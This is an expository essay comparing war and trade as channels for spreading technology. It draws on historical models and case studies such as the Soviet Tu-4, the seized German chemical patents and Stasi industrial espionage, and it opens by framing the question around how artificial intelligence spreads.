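# Whether war spreads technologies and ideas faster than trade, and what the answer implies for the spread of artificial intelligence

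## The claim and how it can be tested

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or an idea from the society that has it to other societies, and then through their population, economy or armed forces. Crops, metals, weapons, scripts and religions have all spread this way, and historians usually count both war and trade among the causes. A world history textbook from McGraw-Hill Education, for instance, lists campaigns of imperial expansion, long-distance trade, migration, disease and religion. A common claim is that war spreads technologies and ideas faster than trade does. This matters for artificial intelligence because a few firms in a few countries lead in it, and how fast others catch up may depend on whether those countries are trading, competing or fighting.

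The claim has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that societies generally acquire technologies and ideas sooner by fighting the people who have them than by trading with them. The weak form is only that war speeds the spread of some technologies or ideas. A few well-dated weapons that crossed a frontier because of a war would be enough to support the weak form, even if war slowed nearly every other kind of exchange. Testing the strong form requires comparing many kinds of technology, and a single large class that spreads faster through trade would refute it.

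Much of the argument about war and technology concerns invention rather than diffusion. H. G. Wells complained in 1908, in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute essay, that household appliances had barely improved in fifty years while rifles and battleships had changed beyond comparison. His complaint is about how fast technologies improve, and a country can improve its rifles every year without any of them reaching its neighbours. The economist John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *war and technological progress* (2015), objects that the claim about invention ignores opportunity cost, meaning what the same people and money would have produced in peacetime. A similar objection applies to diffusion, since a technology that arrived during a war might have arrived anyway.

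Wells's comparison has another weakness because he set weapons against stoves, and weapons, civilian technologies and ideas probably spread at different speeds whatever the channel. The historian William McNeill (1994), in *The Changing Shape of World History*, observed that civilizations borrowed most readily in technological, artistic and military matters, where the reward for copying was obvious. Literary learning met more resistance because it required a foreign language and because guardians of a revered canon did not like to admit that outsiders had anything to teach them. So even if muskets spread faster than philosophy, we would learn little about war and trade without comparing how fast muskets spread through each.

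### Who has held it, and who has held the opposite

A related claim appears in *The Muqaddimah*, a fourteenth-century introduction to history by the North African scholar Ibn Khaldun. He argued that the defeated always want to imitate the victor in everything, including dress, mounts and weapons. He thought they very often make the mistake of attributing their defeat to the victor's perfection or customs, rather than to his solidarity or courage, and so they adopt the customs. His example was the Muslims of Spain in his own day, who had adopted the dress and emblems of the Galician peoples to their north and had even begun to paint pictures on their walls.

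Copying the powerful out of awe is a real way that war could spread ideas, or at least that domination could, since a powerful neighbour seems to be enough. But Ibn Khaldun did not say how fast this happens or compare it with trade. People who copy out of awe may also copy clothing as readily as weapons. A few pages later, he described conquests that destroyed skills. He wrote that nomad conquerors forced craftsmen to work for nothing, so productive work stopped and the settled population scattered.

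The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke came closer to the strong form. According to the Cato Institute essay, he proclaimed that civilization's great strides against barbarism are "only made actual by the sword". But he was generalising about progress, and his remark offers no way to check how fast anything spreads.

*War! What Is It Good For?* (Morris 2014) argues that the winners of wars absorbed the losers into larger societies, whose rulers then suppressed violence at home, and that this made people safer and eventually richer. Morris, an archaeologist and historian, puts the share of people who died violently at 10 to 20 percent in Stone Age societies and 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century. He is the obvious living writer to consult for the claim that war spreads technologies and ideas faster than trade, but his argument is about the size of states. It could be extended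 to diffusion, since conquest puts former strangers under one government, and craftsmen and merchants can then move around safely inside it. But in that account war only creates the conditions for trade to spread technologies and ideas, and Morris himself allows that the benefits of a larger society may take decades or centuries to appear.

Even the claim about state size is disputed. Quiggin, writing as John Q (2019) in *No true war is bad?*, pointed out that two or three dozen states now occupy the territory of the old Roman Empire, after nineteen centuries that included many wars. *The Evolution of War* (Morris, 2012) had already offered a partial answer. It separates "productive" wars, which build large states, from "counterproductive" ones, which break them up, and finds the two roughly in balance across much of Eurasia from about 200 to 1400 CE. Quiggin thinks this lets Morris discount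 any war that does not fit. The distinction matters for diffusion either way, because a war that breaks up a large state may also close the roads through it.

McNeill is harder to place on either side. He called encounters with strangers the main drive wheel of social change, and those strangers could come to trade or to fight. In a later essay, *An Emerging Consensus about World History?*, he gave "organized raid and trade" joint credit for widening those contacts. If he leans either way, it is towards commerce. He wrote that borrowings were often incidental to economic exchange, and he traced the revival of European trade after about 1000 CE partly to the growth of markets in China. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016), a course summary of his book *The Pursuit of Power*, he attributed the faster technological and economic development since about 1500 to market competition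 and military force acting on each other.

The liberal tradition credits commerce mostly with promoting peace and wealth. According to the Cato Institute essay, Immanuel Kant held in 1795 that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war. The nineteenth-century historian Henry Thomas Buckle praised Adam Smith for showing that both sides gain from trade, and Norman Angell argued in the years before the First World War that a nation's prosperity does not depend on its military power. These arguments can be extended to the spread of knowledge, since people who gain from an exchange come back and repeated visits give them time to learn, but this extension again includes no claim about speed.

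The same essay also offers an explanation besides war and trade, which is that "idea entrepreneurs" campaign for an idea until others take it up. Its example is democracy, which people had known of for millennia before it took root in large countries in the late eighteenth century, with no apparent technological or economic advance to explain the change. A test that considers only war and trade may therefore attribute the spread of an idea to one of them when the cause was persuasion.

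### Where the time goes

To compare the speed of two channels, we need to know which interval we are timing. Economists define the adoption lag as the time from a technology's invention, or its first use anywhere, to its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely the country uses the technology after it arrives. The process divides fairly naturally into four parts, and cases from McNeill show that it can stall at any of them.

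1. Learning that the technology exists. Marco Polo and other visitors came home with reports of Chinese skills that astonished Europeans. Before such contact there is nothing to decide.
2. Deciding to get it. McNeill thought that China might have matched Europe's heavy, gun-carrying ships. But the Chinese government banned the construction of ocean-going ships after 1434, for reasons of domestic politics, and made private voyages illegal.
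3. Acquiring the means to make it or buy it. This includes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, so that it moves mainly with people. The Plains Indians of North America needed horses, but they also had to learn from Spaniards in Mexico how to ride and how to shoot from horseback.
4. Bringing it into wide use. A Chinese emperor succeeded in importing large horses from Iran. His soldiers already had steppe ponies, which were hardier and cheaper to keep, and the imported breed never got beyond ceremonies.

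The adoption lag covers the first three parts, and intensity of use depends on the fourth. In practice the parts overlap, since a government may buy a few examples before it has decided whether it wants thousands. Uptake can be fast even after a long lag. By Morris's dates, bronze weapons came into use in Southwest Asia in the late fourth millennium BCE and took until about 2000 BCE to replace stone ones almost completely. They reached the Yellow River valley only around 2000 BCE, more than a thousand years after their first use in Southwest Asia, perhaps by diffusion from Mesopotamia, and replaced stone rapidly there.

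War and trade could easily affect different parts of a technology's spread. Losing a battle to an enemy with better guns shows a ruler unmistakably what the guns can do, and fear of the next battle can settle an argument at court that would otherwise have lasted years. But neither the defeat nor the fear gives the loser a workshop of people who can cast guns. A merchant may offer to sell the guns, and even send someone to explain them, but the ruler may see no urgent reason to buy.

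### The logistic curve

Researchers often describe the fourth part with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of possible users who have the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the fraction at which adoption levels off. The number r sets the speed of adoption, which takes about 4.4/r years to climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths. The midpoint, t0, is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Because the formula never gives exactly zero, the start date has to be set by convention. A convenient choice is the year in which adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, about 2.2/r years before t0.

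Suppose a technology reaches one country under threat of war and another through trade. The numbers here are invented, and we count years from the technology's first use anywhere. In the threatened country, the midpoint is year 10, r is 0.44 and the ceiling is 30 percent, perhaps because few outside the army adopt the technology. In the trading country, the midpoint is year 30, r is 0.22 and the ceiling is 90 percent.

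| Year | Share of users, threatened country | Share of users, trading country |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 15% | 1% |
| 20 | 30% | 9% |
| 30 | 30% | 45% |
| 40 | 30% | 81% |

The threatened country starts in year 5 and takes ten years to reach its ceiling. The trading country starts in year 20 and takes twenty years. Yet from about year 27 the trading country has the larger share of users, and its final share is three times as large. War therefore appears faster when measured by start dates or r, but slower when measured by the share of users in year 40.

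The share also has to refer to a defined population. If one study counts soldiers with rifles and another counts households with electric light, the two values of r describe different populations, and an army is much easier to equip because soldiers take orders. Early in the climb, curves with very different ceilings look almost alike, so a short series of dates provides little information about K. Some technologies also never level off as the formula requires, because something better displaces them, as cavalry displaced the chariot.

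### Why the comparison is hard

Armies and merchants used the same routes. Morris notes that by the last centuries BCE, caravans were crossing the steppe between Manchuria and Hungary, and horsemen were using it as a base to raid the empires to the south. Gunpowder, printing and the compass reached Europe from China between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries. One of McNeill's essays treats this as part of the expansion of China's markets, and the other dates the westward spread of Chinese accomplishments to the time of the Mongol Empire. Both accounts can be right, since the Mongols conquered the route and merchants travelled along it. At sea, merchants were sometimes also the armed force, as European traders after 1500 routinely carried heavy guns.

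The evidence is also biased. As McNeill remarks, trade leaves goods in the ground even where no written records survive. A captive smith who taught his craft to the enemy may leave nothing that an archaeologist could connect with a war, so the archaeological record favours trade. But successful transfers are better documented than failed ones, which may favour war. A state that failed to copy its enemy's weapons in time may have been absorbed into the enemy's empire, and a historian who studies the surviving states will find many that copied promptly.

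Dates for early transfers can be too uncertain to support the argument. The war chariot ought to be a good case for war, since it spread with the armies that used it. But McNeill has charioteers overrunning India around 1500 BCE, while Morris has chariots arriving there in the centuries after the battle of Kadesh in 1274 BCE. The accounts differ by at least two centuries, about as long as the whole journey took by McNeill's dates.

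Some states respond to a threat by buying weapons abroad. If a king buys cannon from a foreign foundry because he fears war, both war and trade contributed to the purchase, and classifying it under only one of them would be wrong. The four-part division lets us credit the threat with a quicker decision and the foundry with a quicker acquisition. It does not show how long the king would have waited in peacetime.

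That last problem is the most serious, because nobody can observe the same technology spreading to the same country without the war. Migrating farmers had already brought wheat from the Near East to China before 2000 BCE, so contact across Asia began before the chariot. We can only guess whether, and when, the chariot would have reached China peacefully. Researchers usually compare neighbours that faced different degrees of threat instead, or follow one technology through several channels and check whether it was already spreading before the fighting began. Both methods require an account of how rivalry affects a state's choices, which is why Philip Hoffman's economic model of military competition and the statistical work of Peter Turchin and colleagues on the history of military technology matter here.

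## Why military rivals copy each other

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known reason why a military threat should speed up adoption. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that because no higher authority protects states, one that fights less effectively than its neighbours may lose territory or even its independence. Rivals therefore watch and imitate whichever power is most successful at war. He expected the weapons and even the strategies of competing states to become more alike as a result.

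On this argument, military rivals decide sooner because waiting is riskier in war than in trade. A weaver who ignores a better loom earns a little less each year and can still buy the loom later, while a ruler who ignores better artillery may lose nothing for twenty years and then lose a province in one summer, at a time his enemy chooses. But Waltz was explaining the direction in which states move, and he did not estimate how long they take.

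### The Prussian army in South America

Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, applied Waltz's neorealist theory to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all rebuilt their armies on European lines in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the chapter *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America* (online 2009), he identified the distinguishing features of the German and French military systems so he could look for them in the South American armies. This check is sensible because a government can say it is copying Prussia and change little beyond its army's uniforms.

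Argentina, Brazil and Chile had admired the French army until Prussia defeated it in 1870 and 1871. In a review excerpted in Far Outliers' blog post *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall agrees that this victory made them want to copy Prussia. He thinks the main achievement of the book he reviews is to show how much each government acted out of fear of the other two. Chile hired a German captain, Emil Körner, in 1885. Argentina opened a war college under a German director in 1900. Brazil sent officers to train in Germany before the First World War, then brought in a French mission after France and its allies won.

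The record fits Waltz fairly well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that war spreads technology. None of the three countries had fought Prussia. They learned from a war between other countries and acquired the know-how in peacetime by paying foreign officers to teach it, which is closer to trade than to war. They were not especially quick either, since Chile took fourteen years after the Prussian victory to hire Körner and Argentina took almost thirty to open its college. The test is also limited because all three countries copied. A stricter test would include states that had equally dangerous neighbours but did not change their armies.

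### Copying for prestige

In the 1990s, the sociologists Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argued instead that governments buy modern weapons partly because the rest of the world expects a proper state to have them. Eyre (1997), in *The very model of the major modern military*, compared acquiring a modern military to acquiring a flag. He studied the spread of weapons from 1960 to 1990 and concluded that the more a country interacted with world culture, the more visibly it asserted its sovereignty through its armed forces. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems*, ask why states regularly import major weapons they do not need for their security at home or abroad.

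Fear and the desire for prestige often lead countries to buy the same weapons. Brazil commissioned its first dreadnought, the newest type of battleship, in 1910, about three years after the British navy commissioned the original. Argentina responded by ordering two to restore the balance. Such a conspicuous weapon could bring prestige, but it could also shell Buenos Aires, so we can't tell from the orders alone which motive mattered more.

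A government's spending after its first purchase is better evidence of its motive than the date of that purchase. A frightened government should keep paying for ammunition, training and reserves that foreign visitors will not see, while one that wants prestige can stop once it has something to show on parade. Prestige could therefore lead a government to adopt a technology quickly but use it little, and a historian who recorded only the date of the first purchase would mistake this for a successful response to a threat. Governments can also copy for prestige without a war, because diplomats and merchants can carry news of what a modern army looks like. Similarly, Ibn Khaldun's Spanish Muslims could copy their neighbours' dress without needing it for defence.

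### Hoffman's tournament

Neither explanation tells us how strong a threat must be before a ruler responds to it. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, built an economic model that does. Two rulers decide whether to compete for a prize worth P, such as territory, glory or a trade monopoly. A ruler who competes pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how many units of men and equipment to mobilise, z1 for ruler 1 and z2 for ruler 2, at unit costs c1 and c2. Hoffman treats the unit costs as political, so they are high where taxpayers revolt and low where nobles volunteer. Ruler 1's chance of winning is his effort divided by total effort, and his expected gain is

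P × z1/(z1 + z2) - c1 × z1 - b

Each ruler spends until the last unit adds as much to his expected winnings as it costs him. For ruler 1, that means P × z2/(z1 + z2)² = c1, and for ruler 2 it means P × z1/(z1 + z2)² = c2. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives total spending:

z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2)

If ruler 2 has the higher unit cost, he is the one who may prefer to stay out. His expected gain from fighting is P × (c1/(c1 + c2))² - b, so he fights only if P is at least b(1 + c2/c1)².

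Suppose that the prize, P, is 100 and the fixed cost, b, is 10. If both unit costs are 1, each ruler mobilises 25 units, has an even chance of winning and can expect to gain 15, so both fight. If ruler 2's unit cost rises to 3, he would mobilise 6.25 units against 18.75, win one time in four and lose 3.75 on average. He therefore stays out, and ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed after paying only the fixed cost. Hoffman assumes that rulers improved their weapons by using them in war, so without fighting the improvement stops. With these numbers, the weaker ruler drops out once his unit cost exceeds about 2.2 times his rival's.

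This result changes if a threatened ruler also loses by staying out. Hoffman allows for a penalty on a ruler who fails to defend himself, which has the same effect as lowering the fixed cost. If ruler 2 would lose 4 by not resisting, he fights, because his average loss from fighting is only 3.75.

| Case (P = 100, b = 10) | Prize needed for both to fight | What happens | Total spending on fighting |
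|---|---|---|---|
| Unit costs 1 and 1 | 40 | Both fight | 50 |
| Unit costs 1 and 3 | 160 | Weaker ruler stays out | 0 |
| Unit costs 1 and 3, penalty of 4 for not resisting | 96 | Both fight | 25 |
| Unit costs 5 and 5 | 40 | Both fight | 10 |

The last row shows how constant war can produce little progress. The rulers are evenly matched, so they fight, but mobilising men and money is so costly for both that they spend only a fifth as much as the pair in the first row. Hoffman uses this to explain why Indian states fought continually but failed to advance gunpowder technology.

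Hoffman's history of Europe is also hard to reconcile with Waltz's emphasis on survival. Between 1550 and 1600, the main European powers were at war 71 percent of the time on average. Yet between 1500 and 1790, no major western European monarch lost his throne after a defeat, except in civil wars. Hoffman thinks these kings fought largely for glory and reputation, while their subjects bore most of the burden. If he is right, military competition can be intense even when rulers do not fear for their survival.

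Hoffman adds copying to his model of how rulers improve weapons. He uses a number f, between 0 and 1, for how easily a ruler can learn from what his predecessor's opponent did. Suppose the unit costs are 1 and 2, so that the stronger ruler mobilises about 22 units and the weaker about 11. If f is 0, each successor learns only from his own side's experience, and the stronger side's successor has twice as much to learn from. If f is 1, both learn from all 33 units and neither gains a technical lead. Real cases fall somewhere between. After the French invaded Italy in 1494 with powerful mobile artillery, Italian architects redesigned fortifications to resist it. After losing the Seven Years' War in 1763, the French redesigned their field guns, but only after long experimentation.

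The comparison with trade depends heavily on what determines f. Hoffman names distance as one obstacle and the need for complementary skills as another, since exporting an innovation could mean moving a whole team, including civilians. Differences of language and religion made this harder, as did tacit knowledge. He thinks f was close to 1 in Europe because distances were short and Europe had highly developed markets for military goods and services. In his account, war gave European rulers a reason to learn and the experience to learn from, while markets carried many of the lessons between them. He treats f as fixed, although a war might lower it by closing a border or raise it by scattering gunsmiths.

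The model assumes no improvement in peacetime, which is a reasonable simplification when people learn mainly by fighting. But the main European powers spent only 23 percent of their time at war between 1850 and 1900, yet their weapons changed enormously. For that period, Hoffman needed a second model, in which states at peace arm against each other and improve their weapons through research.

### Ten thousand years of weapons

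A model can show that an explanation is coherent, but we also want to know what happened across many societies. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, collected data on 373 polities, from independent villages to empires, in 35 areas over almost 10,000 years. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies the society in each area used on a significant scale. They then combined these technologies, which covered metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, into a single score.

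They then used a regression to predict each area's score from its score and other conditions a century earlier. Using earlier conditions helps to separate causes from effects, though they warn that it does not prove causation. An area's earlier score was by far the strongest predictor. Their best model also included the following predictors.

| Predictor, measured a century earlier | Standardised coefficient |
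|---|---|
| Presence of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Relatedness of language to societies with high scores | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Agricultural productivity | 0.020 |

A coefficient of 0.027 means that an area one standard deviation closer to the Silk Routes, on the study's measure, had a score about 0.027 standard deviations higher a century later, other things equal. That difference is small in any one century but can build up over many. The effect of agricultural productivity did not hold in all of the study's checks. A society's size and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

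The Silk Route result could reflect trade, war or both, because raiders used the same routes that connected the merchants of eastern and western Eurasia. Turchin and colleagues interpret it as evidence of both information exchange and competition between states. They had no direct measure of warfare, and they did not separate inventing a technology from adopting it.

Some of their other results lean slightly towards peaceful contact over war. If armies learned mainly from the people they fought, we might expect nearness to well-armed societies to matter, because most states could only fight their neighbours. The researchers found no significant effect of nearness once they had included the other predictors. This is only weak evidence against war, because iron and cavalry also spread geographically and may already account for what neighbours learned from each other. The language result also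 favours peaceful contact, since the researchers doubt that it reflects rivalry. Earlier work had found that competition was most intense between culturally dissimilar societies. They also describe the Arabian Peninsula as adopting much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, when Rome and Persia were drawing it into Silk Route trade, about three centuries before it became a centre of imperial power.

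The result for iron and cavalry is the best evidence for threat as a cause. Turchin and colleagues argue that mounted archers from the steppe forced farming societies to adopt cavalry or to develop better armour, crossbows and walls. The effect remained when they removed metals and animals from the score, so double counting alone does not explain it. But iron is also a better material for many weapons and tools, and a society with iron could make more of them even when no one was attacking it.

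The study supports the claim that connected societies acquired military technology sooner, but it does not show whether those connections helped through war or through trade. It includes no civilian technologies for comparison, and because its observations are a century apart, it cannot distinguish a lag of ten years from one of eighty.

### Threat without copying

A threatened state has good reason to copy only what works against the enemy it faces. Hoffman points out that until at least the seventeenth century guns were of little use against steppe nomads, who had no cities to besiege and could scatter before artillery. Soldiers could not easily fire muskets from horseback, and infantry who chased nomads into the steppe needed too many supplies. China and other states that faced nomads therefore had reason to spend heavily on mounted archers, a technology more than two thousand years old,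 and less reason to keep up with the newest guns.

A state can also fail to copy what it knows it should. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) examines Russia, where governments attempted military reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without fundamentally changing the armed forces. The 1997 attempt followed a humiliating defeat in Chechnya, which should have ended the argument over reform. In 2008, Russia finally began its largest military reform since the creation of the Red Army in 1918.

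Chechnya and the August 2008 war with Georgia both exposed serious weaknesses in the Russian forces, so the threat alone does not seem to explain why reform followed the war with Georgia. One obvious difference is that the Russian state was nearly bankrupt in the late 1990s but had years of oil revenue behind it by 2008. Money is part of what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, and a frightened government short of money may have to rely on what it already has. Russia in the 1990s had a large nuclear arsenal, which made it easier to postpone reforming its conventional army.

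## Captured weapons, seized patents and stolen secrets

A government that decides to copy a rival needs knowledge that the rival will usually refuse to sell. In a conflict, it can get that knowledge by capturing weapons, seizing enemy firms' patents or using spies to steal documents. In the best-known cases, the copier still needed years of work afterwards.

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The American B-29 was the most advanced heavy bomber of the Second World War, and the United States declined to supply it to the Soviet Union, its ally. In 1944, three B-29s in trouble after raids on Japanese targets landed largely intact in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war against Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

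Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber in June 1945. To reverse-engineer it, or work out how to make it by studying examples, Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949, about five years after the B-29 entered combat. Boeing had taken only about two years to get from its prototype contract to the B-29's first flight, so the copyists were no faster over that stretch, even though they knew the design worked.

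Soviet engineers could see from the three aircraft what each part looked like, but not how to make it. American sheet metal was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet metal in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose substitutes and recheck weight and strength throughout. Hundreds of Soviet factories and institutes had to learn to make unfamiliar materials and instruments. Tupolev used Soviet engines from a design bureau that had started in the 1930s by building an American engine under licence, so some of the skill needed to copy the aircraft came from a peacetime purchase.

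The Soviet Union built roughly 850 Tu-4s, its copy of the American B-29, and used one to drop the first Soviet air-delivered atomic bomb in 1951. But the design was already becoming outdated. Boeing's first jet bomber had flown in 1947, and Soviet-built jet fighters drove the B-29 out of daylight raids in Korea by the end of 1951. Tupolev was already designing his own large bomber when Stalin told him to copy the B-29. Copying it probably saved some years, but nobody knows how many.

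### German patents in American hands

Unlike a captured aircraft, a patent is supposed to explain how to make the invention. Before the First World War, German firms dominated organic chemistry, the branch that produced dyes and many drugs, and they received 70 percent of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In 1917, Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents for the war effort, and a week before the armistice of November 1918 it confiscated all of them. The Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926, most of them by 1922.

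Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, asked whether Americans then invented more in the same fields. They counted patents by American inventors, which measures diffusion only indirectly. But a chemist who can improve on a German process has probably understood it, so a rise in American patents is a reasonable sign that Americans had acquired the knowledge.

The American patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena compared the 336 subclasses that contained a licensed patent with the other 6,912 in the same 19 classes of organic chemistry. Tariffs and better scientific training should have helped American chemists in both groups, so the comparison subtracts the growth that would have happened anyway:

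effect of licensing = change in licensed subclasses - change in other subclasses

Each change is the difference between average yearly patents before and after 1919, using data from 1875 to 1939. The licensed subclasses gained between 0.15 and 0.26 more American patents a year than the others. The average subclass had 0.62 a year after 1919, so this is an increase of 24 to 40 percent. Moser and Voena summarize the increase more cautiously, as about 20 percent.

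American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields that were about to grow. But Moser and Voena found no systematic difference between the two groups' trends before the war, and French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no similar rise. The result is weaker when the sample includes only primary subclasses, the main headings under which the office files patents. The increase in that sample was 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, although the number of licences in a subclass still had a detectable effect.

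The delay is more striking than the size of the effect. The increase became detectable in patents granted in 1927 and reached full strength only in the early 1930s. Allowing for the time between application and grant, American invention accelerated six to nine years after the government issued most of the licences.

The firms' difficulties in using the patents explain much of this. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the German firm Bayer's production machinery along with its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it had planned to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. BASF, another German firm, had left crucial details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923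 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents.

Moser and Voena also found that a licence held by Du Pont raised Du Pont's own patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm did. We would expect this if people learned mainly by trying to make the product, though Du Pont may have picked licences that suited research it was already doing.

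So the war gave American firms the legal right to use German chemistry but removed some of the people who could have taught it to them. A firm that buys a licence from a willing seller can also ask for engineers. But Moser and Voena compared licensed chemicals with unlicensed ones, not with chemicals Americans had licensed by agreement, so their study can't show which route was faster.

German industry kept competing and inventing after the seizure, while the Americans were catching up. German inventors received 32 American patents in these classes in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* that the American licensing was associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany.

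### Soviet atomic espionage

Spies can obtain knowledge that its owner has never published. The Soviet Union received its first reports of British atomic research in 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos with a British team, gave his Soviet contacts a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, passed on information independently, so Soviet scientists could check the two men's reports against each other. In August 1949, about four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed the American design.

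The stolen reports spared Soviet physicists some dead ends, but the Soviet Union still had to build the industry needed to make a bomb. It had little uranium in 1945 and had to find and mine more. It also had to build reactors and plants to produce plutonium, and its first production reactor did not start until 1948. The physicists repeated many of the American measurements and calculations. Their scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could tell only a few colleagues where his information came from, and nobody could be certain that the reports were accurate or even genuine.

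The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which suggests they would not have been far behind without Fuchs. Material may have mattered nearly as much as secrets. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov reportedly thought this find had saved about a year. Both figures are informed guesses about a single programme, and the savings may overlap because a bomb required both a design and uranium.

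### East German industrial espionage

East German records allow something closer to a measurement. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged each piece of scientific and technical information that arrived from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the database's 189,725 entries, which came from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer. The most prolific worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344.

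Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords on each entry to sort the information into 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for patenting on both sides, the initial gap and lasting differences between sectors.

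The gap narrowed where more information arrived. An increase in information of one standard deviation, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), the figure in the published version of the study is 7.3 points.

The Stasi may have concentrated on sectors that East Germany was already modernising, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants already in place at the start of the period, and again using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects.

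In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Using the working paper's figure for 1989, that would be a drop from about 35 percent of the West German level to about 30 percent. The working paper estimated a smaller effect, with West Germany's lead growing only from 189 to about 195 percent without espionage. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size depends heavily on the method.

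The effect was much larger in electronics, the sector that the Stasi targeted most. According to the working paper, West Germany's lead there was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been an estimated 562 percent without the espionage. By 1970, East German engineers had taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, announced in 1964. By 1973, a factory in Dresden was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986, the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material between May and September 1988. East Germany showed off a sample chip that year but never mass-produced it.

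The researchers used three-year periods because they thought a single year was too short for new information to affect a factory's output. With one-year periods, the effect was weaker but still present. Stolen information therefore seems to have become useful within a few years, faster than the American chemical firms managed. But the two studies measure different things, and a factory can raise its output with a borrowed technique long before its chemists are ready to patent one of their own.

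Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and judges the programme a failure, because scientific work needs openness and the Stasi insisted on secrecy. East Germany relied on spies partly because Western governments had restricted the sale of advanced goods to the communist bloc. Relative to output, West Germany imported about eight times as much. The rivalry that made stealing worthwhile had also closed off much of the trade through which East Germany might have got the same technology.

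### Whether modern weapons can still be copied

Most of the benefit to East Germany came from a few high-quality items, and it was largest in sectors already close to the West German level. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, offer an explanation that would fit this pattern. They argue that copying a weapon is worthwhile only if the copier can cheaply build the industry needed to use foreign designs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions often held around 1900, but in their view neither holds now for the most advanced weapons.

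Their main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 needed 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Finding and fixing these faults depends on tacit knowledge and organisational routines.

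Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought in 1909, about three years after Britain. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and its nearest Chinese counterpart, the J-20, followed 12 years later, in 2017, even though China seemed to have better conditions for copying, with a globalised economy and extensive cyber espionage.

*Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) cites reports that China had taken more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines over 15 years. Yet China still could not make reliable engines powerful enough for its best fighters, and one engine under development had exploded in a ground test. The article adds that even the inventor of a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. When the US Navy refurbished its Trident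 warheads, it found that nobody could reproduce a material made in the 1980s, because the staff had left without writing everything down. Relearning how to make it took more than ten years and $69 million.

They do allow that theft can be decisive for a country with only one obstacle left. The Soviet bomb fits this only in part. Soviet physicists could use what Fuchs told them, but in 1945 the programme still lacked uranium and the plants to produce plutonium.

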